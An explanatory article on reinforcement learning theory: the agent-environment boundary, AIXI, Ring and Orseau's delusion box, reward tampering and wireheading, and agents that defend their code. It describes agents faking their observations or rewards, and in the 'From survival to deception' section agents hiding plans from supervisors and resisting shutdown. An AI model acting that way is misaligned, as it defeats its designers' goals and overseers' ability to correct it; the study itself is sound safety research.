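# The self-world boundary and the delusion box in reinforcement learning agents

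## Agents, environments and the line between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and designers choose it so that a high total should mean the agent has done its task well. Programs have learned Go and chess this way, and developers train language models with the same methods.

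A reinforcement learning agent can get a high total reward by doing its task, but it may also be able to get one by changing its own inputs, whatever the state of the task. The best-known version of this second possibility is the delusion box, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. It is an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Whether an agent would use the box depends on what its goal is about. People often confuse this question with whether an agent can tell itself apart from the world, that is, whether it knows which events it caused and which moving objects are its own limbs. Distinguishing the two questions requires knowing where the boundary between an agent and everything else lies in the theory.

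### The interaction loop

Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives an observation $O_t$ at time step $t$ and outputs an action $A_t$, and the environment responds with the next observation, $O_{t+1}$. The history is the record of observations and actions so far, $H_t = O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

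Conversely, the environment is a rule that maps the history and the latest action, with some randomness, to the next observation. The mathematics doesn't mark either side as the self, because swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out.

Many introductions start with the easier case where the agent sees the complete state of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, presents the loop this way but adds that real systems often do not observe the full state, and may then need memory or a way to estimate what they cannot see. For example, an agent that views the floor through a camera receives only pixels.

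Reward is a single number, $R_t$, at each step. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, devote a chapter to the loop, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and there they define the agent's aim as the largest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

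$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

"Expected" means the average over all possible outcomes. A steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Silver and colleagues define a reward as "a special scalar observation". It reaches the agent from outside, as a camera image does, and the return adds up the rewards the agent has received. The designer hopes that these numbers track the state of the world. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish the intended reward $R^*(s)$, which depends on the true state $s$, from the implemented reward $\tilde{R}(o)$, which depends only on the observation $o$. The implemented reward is an observation-defined reward, so it is the same for a clean room and a dirty room if both produce the same observation.

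### Where the line falls

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment further in than the intuitive boundary of an animal's skin or a robot's casing. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware therefore belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, and the agent is only the part that chooses. Silver and colleagues also treat the agent as the decision-making entity alone and count its body, if it has one, as part of the environment.

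Sutton and Barto also treat reward as external to the agent. An animal or a robot presumably computes its reward somewhere inside its own body, but they count that computation as part of the environment because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may therefore know exactly how its reward depends on its actions, much as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

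Where the boundary is drawn is partly a matter of convenience. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto ask whether the actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques where the tyres meet the road, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. Other authors draw the boundary differently. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* defines an agent as a body plus a controller, so its sensors and actuators are inside it. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes research in which the agent evaluates the reward within itself, though it still cannot rewrite the reward function during its lifetime. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can move as an agent's control and understanding grow.

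For tampering, the word "arbitrarily" matters more than the exact position of the line. A robot cannot make its reward 1 by deciding that it is 1. But its camera and reward circuit are now part of the environment, which its actions can affect, and a robot with an arm can do a lot to a camera. The designer assumes that the reward is beyond the robot's reach, and that assumption may be false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game needs some sensor or set of transistors to compute it, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware.

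A stricter picture is the Cartesian boundary, which Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* defines as a border that lets only sensory information in and only motor output out. Poole and Mackworth make a similar assumption in *Agents Situated in Environments*, where they write that whatever does not affect an agent's inputs cannot affect its action. No event in a Cartesian world can kill the agent or alter how it thinks. Arbital's two examples of violations are a psychedelic mushroom, which changes the agent's processing rather than just giving it new sensations, and an anvil that the agent drops on its own head. A dualistic agent is one modelled as having a Cartesian boundary between it and its environment. Any real robot is an embedded agent, meaning that it is a physical part of the world it acts in.

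A perfectly sealed boundary between agent and environment would not rule out the delusion box. A picture placed in front of a camera lens reaches the agent as ordinary sensory input, and nothing has to alter the agent itself. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* draws a similar distinction. Corrupting the inputs of a reward function requires only that the function has incomplete information about the world, while changing the function or its output requires an embedded agent.

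### AIXI

The standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner in an unknown world. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and drops those that contradict its history. It gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version in one line, which reads as follows if $e_i$ stands for the percept of cycle $i$, the pair of observation $o_i$ and reward $r_i$:

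$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on a sequence of actions. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches both the percepts (observations and rewards) AIXI has already received and the future percepts it is considering. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024. The large bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle, $k$, to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. AIXI averages over the percepts that might come next, chooses the best action in reply,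 and continues this way to the last cycle, much as a chess program searches through moves and replies.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as "only limit-computable", which means that a program can approach the right action, but no one can ever be sure that it has reached it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also cites later results showing that a badly chosen weighting of the programs can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best behaviour. AIXI is used here as a limiting case, because if even AIXI would corrupt its own inputs, a shortage of computing power cannot be the explanation.

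In each cycle AIXI receives a percept $o_k r_k$, an observation paired with a reward, and the bracket sums only the received rewards. The formula treats AIXI's actions as inputs to $q$ but places the process that selects them outside $q$, across a Cartesian border. Hutter asked whether a robot with AIXI for a brain would "take drugs", that is, hack its own reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and lose its long-term reward, and he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for more. This argument depends entirely on the robot's death, so it doesn't apply to an agent that could tamper with its reward and survive.

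### A cleaning robot and three ways to fail

Amodei and colleagues illustrate many of their problems with an office cleaning robot. They observe that if the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. The rest of this discussion uses a slightly more detailed robot with wheels, a brush, an arm and a camera. Its designer wants the floor to be clean. At every step, a small program gives the robot a reward of 1 if the camera image shows a clean floor and 0 otherwise.

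If the robot behaves badly, it may be taking its own cleaning as evidence of dirt. Suppose it learned to make predictions from recordings of a human operator in which half of the patches of floor were dirty, and the operator ran the brush on nine dirty patches in ten but only one clean patch in ten. In the recordings, a running brush therefore means dirt nine times out of ten. Now the robot starts the brush itself, for reasons unrelated to the patch in front of it. Its model treats this action like any other data and raises the probability of dirt from 50 to 90 per cent, although the robot has learned nothing about the floor. This error is called an auto-suggestive delusion. The model should instead treat the robot's own choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which comes from outside the causal model and so gives no evidence about the causes that would normally have produced the action.

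In a different fault, the robot mistakes its own arm for an obstacle. When the arm swings into view, the robot detects an object close ahead and swerves, but the arm moves with it. Sutton and Barto count the arm as part of the environment, so their formalism does not single this out as a mistake about the self. The robot has just failed to learn that one part of its environment moves whenever it sends certain commands.

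Or the robot may hold a printed picture of a clean floor in front of its lens. This robot correctly predicts that the floor will stay dirty, that the camera will show the picture and that the program will give a reward of 1 at every step, so its beliefs need no correction. The fault is in the goal, which the designer defined in terms of the camera image. Better knowledge of causes would correct the error about the brush, and better knowledge of its body would stop the robot from fleeing its own arm, but better knowledge would mostly help the robot with the picture cover its lens.

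Africa and Ting prove that tampering beats honest action in a simple case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A tampering action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most $r_{task}$ on average, which is less than 1. With discount factor $\gamma$, tampering forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could earn. Taking one honest action and then behaving as well as possible is worth at most $r_{task} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{task}$, which is positive whatever the value of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{task} = 0.8$, tampering forever is worth 10, while starting with an honest action is worth at most 9.8.

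This proof depends heavily on its assumptions. If the picture takes a long time to put up, or keeps falling off, the robot can earn more reward by actually cleaning. It may also need a clear view to find its charger. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has this reason to keep its observations informative when its reward function uses the same observations. If the scoring program has its own camera, the robot can cover that camera and still see.

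### Names for tampering

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term in this broad sense, as another name for specification gaming. Covering the lens is reward hacking, and so is parking with the camera facing the one clean corner of the room, even though the second does not tamper with the camera or the scoring program.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the term a narrower, formal meaning, under which a proxy reward function is hackable if it reverses the true reward function's ranking of some pair of options. In one example, a robot's true rewards for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, so cleaning only the kitchen (3) is better than cleaning the other two rooms (2.5). A simplified proxy that reverses this ranking leads the robot to clean the wrong rooms, even though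 no one has tampered with its sensors.

Reward tampering is a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers the reward. Everitt and colleagues divide it into tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that scores the images, and tampering with that function's input. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a model of input tampering. Input tampering needs a careful definition because a robot also changes the scoring program's input whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as input tampering only if it pushes the relation between the observations and the task-relevant features of the world outside the designers' intended range. They mention the picture in front of the camera as a case that a looser definition would miss, since the camera still shows what is in front of it.

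Real cases can be hard to classify. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They list this as reward hacking and distinguish it from manipulation of the measurement process, although the trick works entirely by producing a misleading camera image.

Wireheading is the oldest of these words and the least settled. It goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In its wide sense it is an older name for reward tampering of every sort, and *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats both terms as labels for direct manipulation of the reward channel. Many authors mean something narrower:

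- Everitt and colleagues mention the word as a name for tampering with the reward function or its output.
- Africa and Ting tie it to the observation channel.
- *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for an agent that overwrites the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm.
- Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies it to an agent that resets the internal "needs" which its reward function reads, and remarks that in Everitt and colleagues' terms this is input tampering.
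- *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading and reward tampering as two separate categories out of six.

A result about "wireheading" can therefore concern the robot's camera, the program that scores its images, or the number that the program sends.

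## The delusion box and the agents that use it

The delusion box in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) produces any observation the agent chooses. Unlike a picture that a robot holds in front of its camera, which takes time and effort to hold up and may fall, the box takes no effort to use and never breaks. Whether an agent uses it therefore depends almost entirely on the agent's goal.

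According to a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before Ring and Orseau's paper that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of learning what its users wanted to teach it. Ring and Orseau turned this worry into a formal model and applied it to agents with other goals as well. They concluded that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would all use the box, and that an agent seeking knowledge mostly would not.

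### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into an inner environment, which contains the floor, the dirt and the rest of the office, and a delusion box that sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle$$

Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as starting the brush, and $d_t$ is a program for the box. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with its true output, $o^e_t$. The box then runs the program on that output, and the agent receives the result:

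$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, the box runs the identity program, which returns its input unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is. If the agent sends a program that ignores its input and returns an image of a clean floor, the agent sees a clean floor from then on.

The agent can program the box and act on the inner environment in the same step, so faking an observation takes no time away from its other actions. The inner environment does not receive the program. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts and must learn this from experience. $P(DB)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing.

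Ring and Orseau intend the box as an abstraction of many possible shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later formalised a narrower version that alters only the reward, in a way that depends on the state of the world. If a robot has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, the world is in a state where the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward would have been. That robot needs to tamper only once, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent chooses a program for the box at every step.

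### Four goals

The agents in the paper all plan as AIXI does. If $h$ is a history and $|h|$ is its length, the value of $h$ at time $t$ is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

The utility function $u(h)$ measures how good it is to have reached history $h$. The horizon function $w$ sets how much that moment counts when seen from time $t$, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. AIXI sets these probabilities by preferring short programs, but Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the box also hold for any other way of setting them.

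The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to $m$ steps ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to $m$ steps ahead, equally |
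| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which is highest when the history was least probable in advance | Only the step exactly $m$ steps ahead |

The paper's term for the reward-seeking agent is "reinforcement-learning agent." None of the utilities refers directly to the state of the inner environment. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal is a condition on its observations, so a goal such as "the floor is clean" has to become something like "the camera shows a clean floor."

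### The reward-seeking agent

This agent's observation, $o_t = \langle \tilde{o}_t, r_t \rangle$, consists of a reward $r_t$ and everything else, $\tilde{o}_t$. If the delusion box exists, a program that replaces $r_t$ with 1 gives the agent the highest possible reward at every step. The remaining question is how sure the agent must be that the box exists before choosing to use it.

Let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward per step that the agent expects without the box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step in worlds that have a box, and it gets at least 0 in worlds that don't. The value of using the box is therefore at least

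$$v_{\text{yes}} \geq P(DB)$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar{r}$ in worlds that have one. In other worlds it might do better than that, but it can never get more than 1. So

$$v_{\text{no}} \leq P(DB)\,\bar{r} + (1 - P(DB))$$

The agent must prefer the box once the lower bound on $v_{\text{yes}}$ passes the upper bound on $v_{\text{no}}$. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives $P(DB)\,(2-\bar{r}) > 1$, or

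$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that gets no reward from its task ($\bar{r} = 0$) switches by the time it is 50 per cent sure of the box. The threshold rises to 67 per cent with $\bar{r} = 0.5$ and 91 per cent with $\bar{r} = 0.9$, because an agent that does its task well has more to lose and needs better evidence. But the threshold is below 1 whenever the task gives less than the maximum reward, so enough evidence will always make such an agent switch.

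These thresholds are upper bounds on the probability at which the agent would switch, because the calculation makes pessimistic assumptions about the box and optimistic ones about the alternative. Suppose instead that honest work earns $\bar{r}$ in every world, and that trying to use a missing box earns nothing. The agent then switches as soon as $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar{r}$, so for $\bar{r} = 0.5$ the threshold is 50 per cent rather than 67. If the agent still collects $\bar{r}$ after a failed attempt, it switches at any positive probability.

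It is less clear that $P(DB)$ would rise far enough. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate is high enough for the argument. Agents of this type don't always explore so thoroughly. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), mentions a result that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour. A robot that earns 0.9 per step by cleaning might never try the action that would reveal the box.

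A long horizon makes this less likely. Suppose the robot plans 1,000 steps ahead and could find out in a single step whether the box exists. If the trial fails, the robot loses one step's reward of 0.9. If it succeeds, the robot gains an extra 0.1 on each of the 1,000 steps, or 100 in total. The trial is then worth making if $P(DB)$ is above about 0.9 per cent. A real agent's prior may or may not be that high.

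Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for something more rigorous. Hibbard likewise describes the arguments as "not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau ran no experiments, but the idea was later tried in a small grid world in a demonstration called AIXIjs. The central inequality for the reward-seeking agent is still simple enough to check by hand, and the weak point is the assumption about exploration.

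### Who is deluded?

The word "delusion" suits the reward-seeking agent badly. Its program can overwrite the reward and pass everything else through:

$$d(\langle \tilde{o}, r \rangle) = \langle \tilde{o}, 1 \rangle$$

A cleaning robot with this program still sees the dirty floor. Ring and Orseau compare the agent with a human drug user but add that, unlike the human, the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. So a reward-seeking agent can use a delusion box without having any false beliefs.

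Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible by any available means, and its goal doesn't connect them to any pattern in the world. Ring and Orseau argue that learning about the world only raises $P(DB)$, so a better-informed agent uses the box sooner.

The office robot with a picture has to fake its camera image to fake its reward, so it loses its view of the floor. To match the reward-seeking agent in the paper, it would need a second camera, or access to the wire that carries the reward from the scoring program.

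### The goal-seeking agent

Now suppose the robot has a goal instead of a reward, and the goal is to see three images in a row that show a clean floor. Cleaning the floor and collecting these images would take ten steps, while the box can show three such images in three steps. Utility halves with each step of delay, so success is worth $2^{-3}$, or 1/8, if the robot uses the box and $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, if it cleans the floor.

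The quick route works only if the box exists, which makes it worth at least $P(DB)/8$. The robot therefore uses the box once

$$P(DB) > 2^{3-10} = 2^{-7} = \frac{1}{128}$$

A belief of less than 1 per cent is enough. In general, the threshold is $2^{n-l}$, where $n$ is the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal and $l$ is the number of steps in the honest route. Each additional step in the honest route halves the threshold. If the honest route takes only $n$ steps, the threshold is 1 and the box offers no advantage.

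This threshold is far below the reward-seeking agent's 50 to 91 per cent, but the two are not directly comparable because they rest on different assumptions. The reward calculation allows for the possibility that honest work earns a perfect reward in a world without a box. The goal calculation assumes that the honest route takes ten steps whether or not there is a box. The steep discount also accounts for a large part of the difference. If utility fell by 1 per cent per step instead of by half, the threshold for the same task would be $0.99^7$, or about 93 per cent, so a patient goal-seeking agent would need to be nearly certain that the box exists before giving up a route it knows will work.

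Unlike the reward-seeking agent, this agent has to replace its ordinary observations, which Ring and Orseau describe as blinding itself to the real world. But like the robot with the picture, it knows the images are fake.

### The prediction-seeking agent

A busy office is hard to predict, so an agent whose goal is to make correct predictions would prefer to watch a screen that never changes, which the delusion box can provide.

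Ring and Orseau use a result about universal prediction to show that the agent would find this out in time. A predictor that gives the true environment $q$ a prior weight of $\rho(q)$ makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ errors before it learns to predict that environment, because each error rules out candidates holding at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose the real office has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, while all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-50}$. With logarithms to base 2, the agent needs about 50 errors to become convinced that it lives in some world with a box, but about 1,000 to learn to predict the office. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence.

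The error count includes only errors in predicting what the agent actually sees. An agent that sent the box only the identity program could learn to predict its observations well without discovering the box. This argument therefore also needs the assumption about exploration.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeking one. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the worlds that could have produced its history. Its utility therefore rises as its experience rules out more worlds.

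The agent learns nothing about the office from images it has programmed itself. However long it watches them, the remaining weight cannot fall below $\rho(Q_B)$, the combined weight of all the worlds that contain a box. Observing the inner environment can bring the remaining weight down towards $\rho(q_b)$, the smaller weight of the single true world, so the agent has a reason to keep looking at the office.

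The statement is more limited than this summary suggests. It applies only to an idealised version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and it rules out only *consistent* use of the box. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds the conditions that the agent cannot predict the environment and that programs in the box cannot generate random observations. If they could, the box would give the agent an endless source of improbable histories, and it would not need the office.

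Ordinary noise in the environment causes the same problem. Imagine that the agent can watch one of two machines for ten steps:

- Machine A shows the result of a new fair coin flip at each step.
- Machine B shows the same face every time. It is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the agent doesn't yet know which.

Any particular sequence from machine A has a probability of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, and the sequence from machine B has a probability of 1/2. The 2011 agent prefers the less probable history, so it watches machine A, although the flips will never help it predict anything. In the 2011 framework each possible world is a deterministic program, so a fair coin is represented by a large collection of programs that each produce a particular sequence of heads and tails, rather than by a single hypothesis that the coin is fair. Every flip rules out half of these programs by weight, so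 the agent counts each flip as new information, however many it has already seen.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the design. Their agent, KL-KSA, can consider worlds that are themselves random, and its goal is to gain information about which world it is in. The "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $w(\nu)$ is the weight of a possible world $\nu$ at the start and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is its weight after history $h$, the information gained in bits is

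$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu)}$$

If the agent already knows that machine A flips a fair coin, no result changes these weights, and it gains 0 bits however long it watches. Machine B gives it 1 bit at the first step and nothing afterwards. The agent now looks at machine B once and moves on, and it isn't drawn to a delusion box that flips coins either. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. In their toy experiments, it behaved as the theory predicts.

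Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Orseau considers it an advantage that the agent needs no teacher to supply rewards, but this is also its main drawback for a designer who wants a particular job done. A knowledge-seeking robot would observe the dirt accurately but sweep it up only if sweeping taught it something. Hibbard objects that the utility function is very specialised and that the agent would still be prone to harmful behaviour in pursuit of its goal. Hibbard instead proposes defining utility over a learned model of the world, which would let designers choose the goal.

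### The Simpleton Gambit

So far the agent's own program has been safe from interference. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), drops part of this protection by letting the agent modify its own code and letting the environment read it. The environment still cannot write to the code.

Read access is enough for the environment to offer the agent the "Simpleton Gambit", the highest possible reward if the agent turns itself into a "simpleton", a program that takes the same default action forever. An agent that maximises future reward accepts. AlexMennen notes in *Simpleton Gambit* that an agent that only imagines it has received this offer ends up badly off, because after the change it can no longer do anything to improve its reward.

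Whether other agents accept depends on which goals they use to judge the future. Heinisch considers agents whose utility functions can change over time. One judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end, and always accepts. Another adds up the utility it will experience at each step, measured by the utility function it will have at that step. It accepts if the promised future utility outweighs what it loses, by its present utility function, when it makes the change. A commenter on the post proposed an agent that judges all future events by its present utility function, which would refuse to swap its goals for easier ones.

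Hibbard notes that the companion paper gives no rule for choosing between programs of equal value, and adds the rule that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement. Hibbard then proves that, under this rule, the agent will never change its program if its discount rate is constant and the environment can neither read nor write the program. The Simpleton Gambit violates the condition on reading, because the environment has to check what the agent has become. The proof also doesn't rule out using the delusion box. An agent can keep its original program forever and still use the box, because the box is an improvement by that program's standards. Ring and Orseau say the same of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

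### Agents that can die

In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can write to the agent's code as well as read it. The code is now stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is there. The agent's action has three parts, $\langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$, where $c'_t$ is the code the agent proposes for its next step. The environment returns an observation together with $c_t$, the code that will run, which may be quite different from the code the agent proposed. Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal, because it can lose the program that pursues its goal.

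A survival agent serves as a comparison. Its utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original code $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become too cautious. Suppose an action deletes its program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent considers this sufficiently probable, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

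Ring and Orseau then argue that, in a special case, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The case has two conditions:

- Only two programs are possible. One is the reward-seeking agent and the other is a simpleton that always takes the same action, never changes back and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can receive the full output of the inner environment, including information about its true reward, alongside the altered reward. It can therefore use the box without going blind.

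While the original program is running, the optimal agent has the box set the reward to 1 at every step, since a lower reward would be suboptimal. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0 from then on. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. (This argument uses the code from one step earlier than the definition does, but the difference matters little over a long horizon.) Both agents have the same horizon and the same knowledge, so they choose the same actions. The state of the floor no longer affects the reward-seeking agent's choices unless it affects the safety of the agent's code.

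This special case is relevant to Hutter's view that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably not "take drugs", because doing so would kill it. The agent fakes its reward but still sees the world clearly, and can use what it sees to stay alive.

The result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If its one fixed action told the box to output a reward of 1, the reward would be 1 under either program, and the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to prefer its own code. The survival agent would still defend its code. The Simpleton Gambit shows the same difference, since there the reward-seeking agent gives up its code in exchange for reward. It protects its code only when its reward depends on that code. In a dangerous world that may be true most of the time, because a simpleton cannot defend the box. Ring and Orseau's broader claim, that real reward-seeking agents could behave like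 survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", is therefore plausible. But their argument establishes it only for the two-program case and for an agent that already knows its environment. They assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent has to cover its senses to use the box, so it cannot see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box, unless that is more dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has a similar dilemma, because looking around helps it survive but also exposes it to events it fails to predict.

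The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to keep its code, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions. But its goal requires more than survival. Ring and Orseau show this with a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but it can be intact and learn nothing new, so its utility differs from the survival agent's.

### From survival to deception

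*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to advanced AI systems under human supervision. An agent that maximises its total future reward and could tamper with that reward has to make sure that humans don't switch it off or undo the tampering. If humans would intervene when they discovered its plans, its best strategy is to hide those plans until it can prevent the intervention. The paper concludes that the mere possibility of future tampering would give such an agent strong incentives to preserve itself and deceive humans.

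This conclusion needs assumptions that are not in Ring and Orseau's model, which contains no supervisors. The agent has to know that humans can stop it and would want to. It also has to plan far enough ahead, since an agent that considers only the next ten steps has no reason to prepare for a shutdown next week.

A robot that doesn't tamper with its reward also has an incentive to survive. A robot that earns 0.8 per step by cleaning loses 800 if someone switches it off with 1,000 steps to go, and one that has faked a reward of 1 per step loses 1,000, only a quarter more. The larger difference is that the honest robot has to keep cleaning to earn its reward, while the tampering robot can devote every action to staying switched on.

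## Whether reward data can tell an agent what the reward is for

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent pursues the reward itself, so what its designers meant the reward to measure makes no difference to it. A designer might instead build an agent that treats its rewards as information. This agent would learn from a reward of 1 that something in the world had gone well, but it would have to work out what. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that rewards cannot show what went well, because the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and no later observation can prove it wrong.

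In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose designer wants it to put one apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when they see an apricot. At first the agent can do very little, so it can earn the reward only by supplying an apricot. A more capable agent could make a fake apricot, seize the button, or alter the signal between the button and its own input. The early rewards fit the goal of getting the button pressed just as well as the designer's goal of putting an apricot on the plate.

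### The magic box

The person watching the plate might make mistakes, which complicates the argument. Cohen and colleagues remove this complication with a "magic box" that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. Cohen explains the example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it must learn from experience how its actions change the number.

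At least two hypotheses explain the rewards it gets:

- The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, which is some distance from the agent.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same. Both hypotheses then give the history $h$ the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds where they started:

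$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid h)}{P(\text{distal}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

A million more honest rewards would not change this ratio.

The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The camera then reads the paper, so the reward is 1 whatever the box shows, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No reward can contradict the proximal hypothesis, because every reward passes through the camera.

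A subtler distal hypothesis does fit the test result. Under this hypothesis, the box is what matters, and a covered camera gives false readings of it. But the proximal hypothesis fits too, so the agent's choice between them again depends on what it believed at the start.

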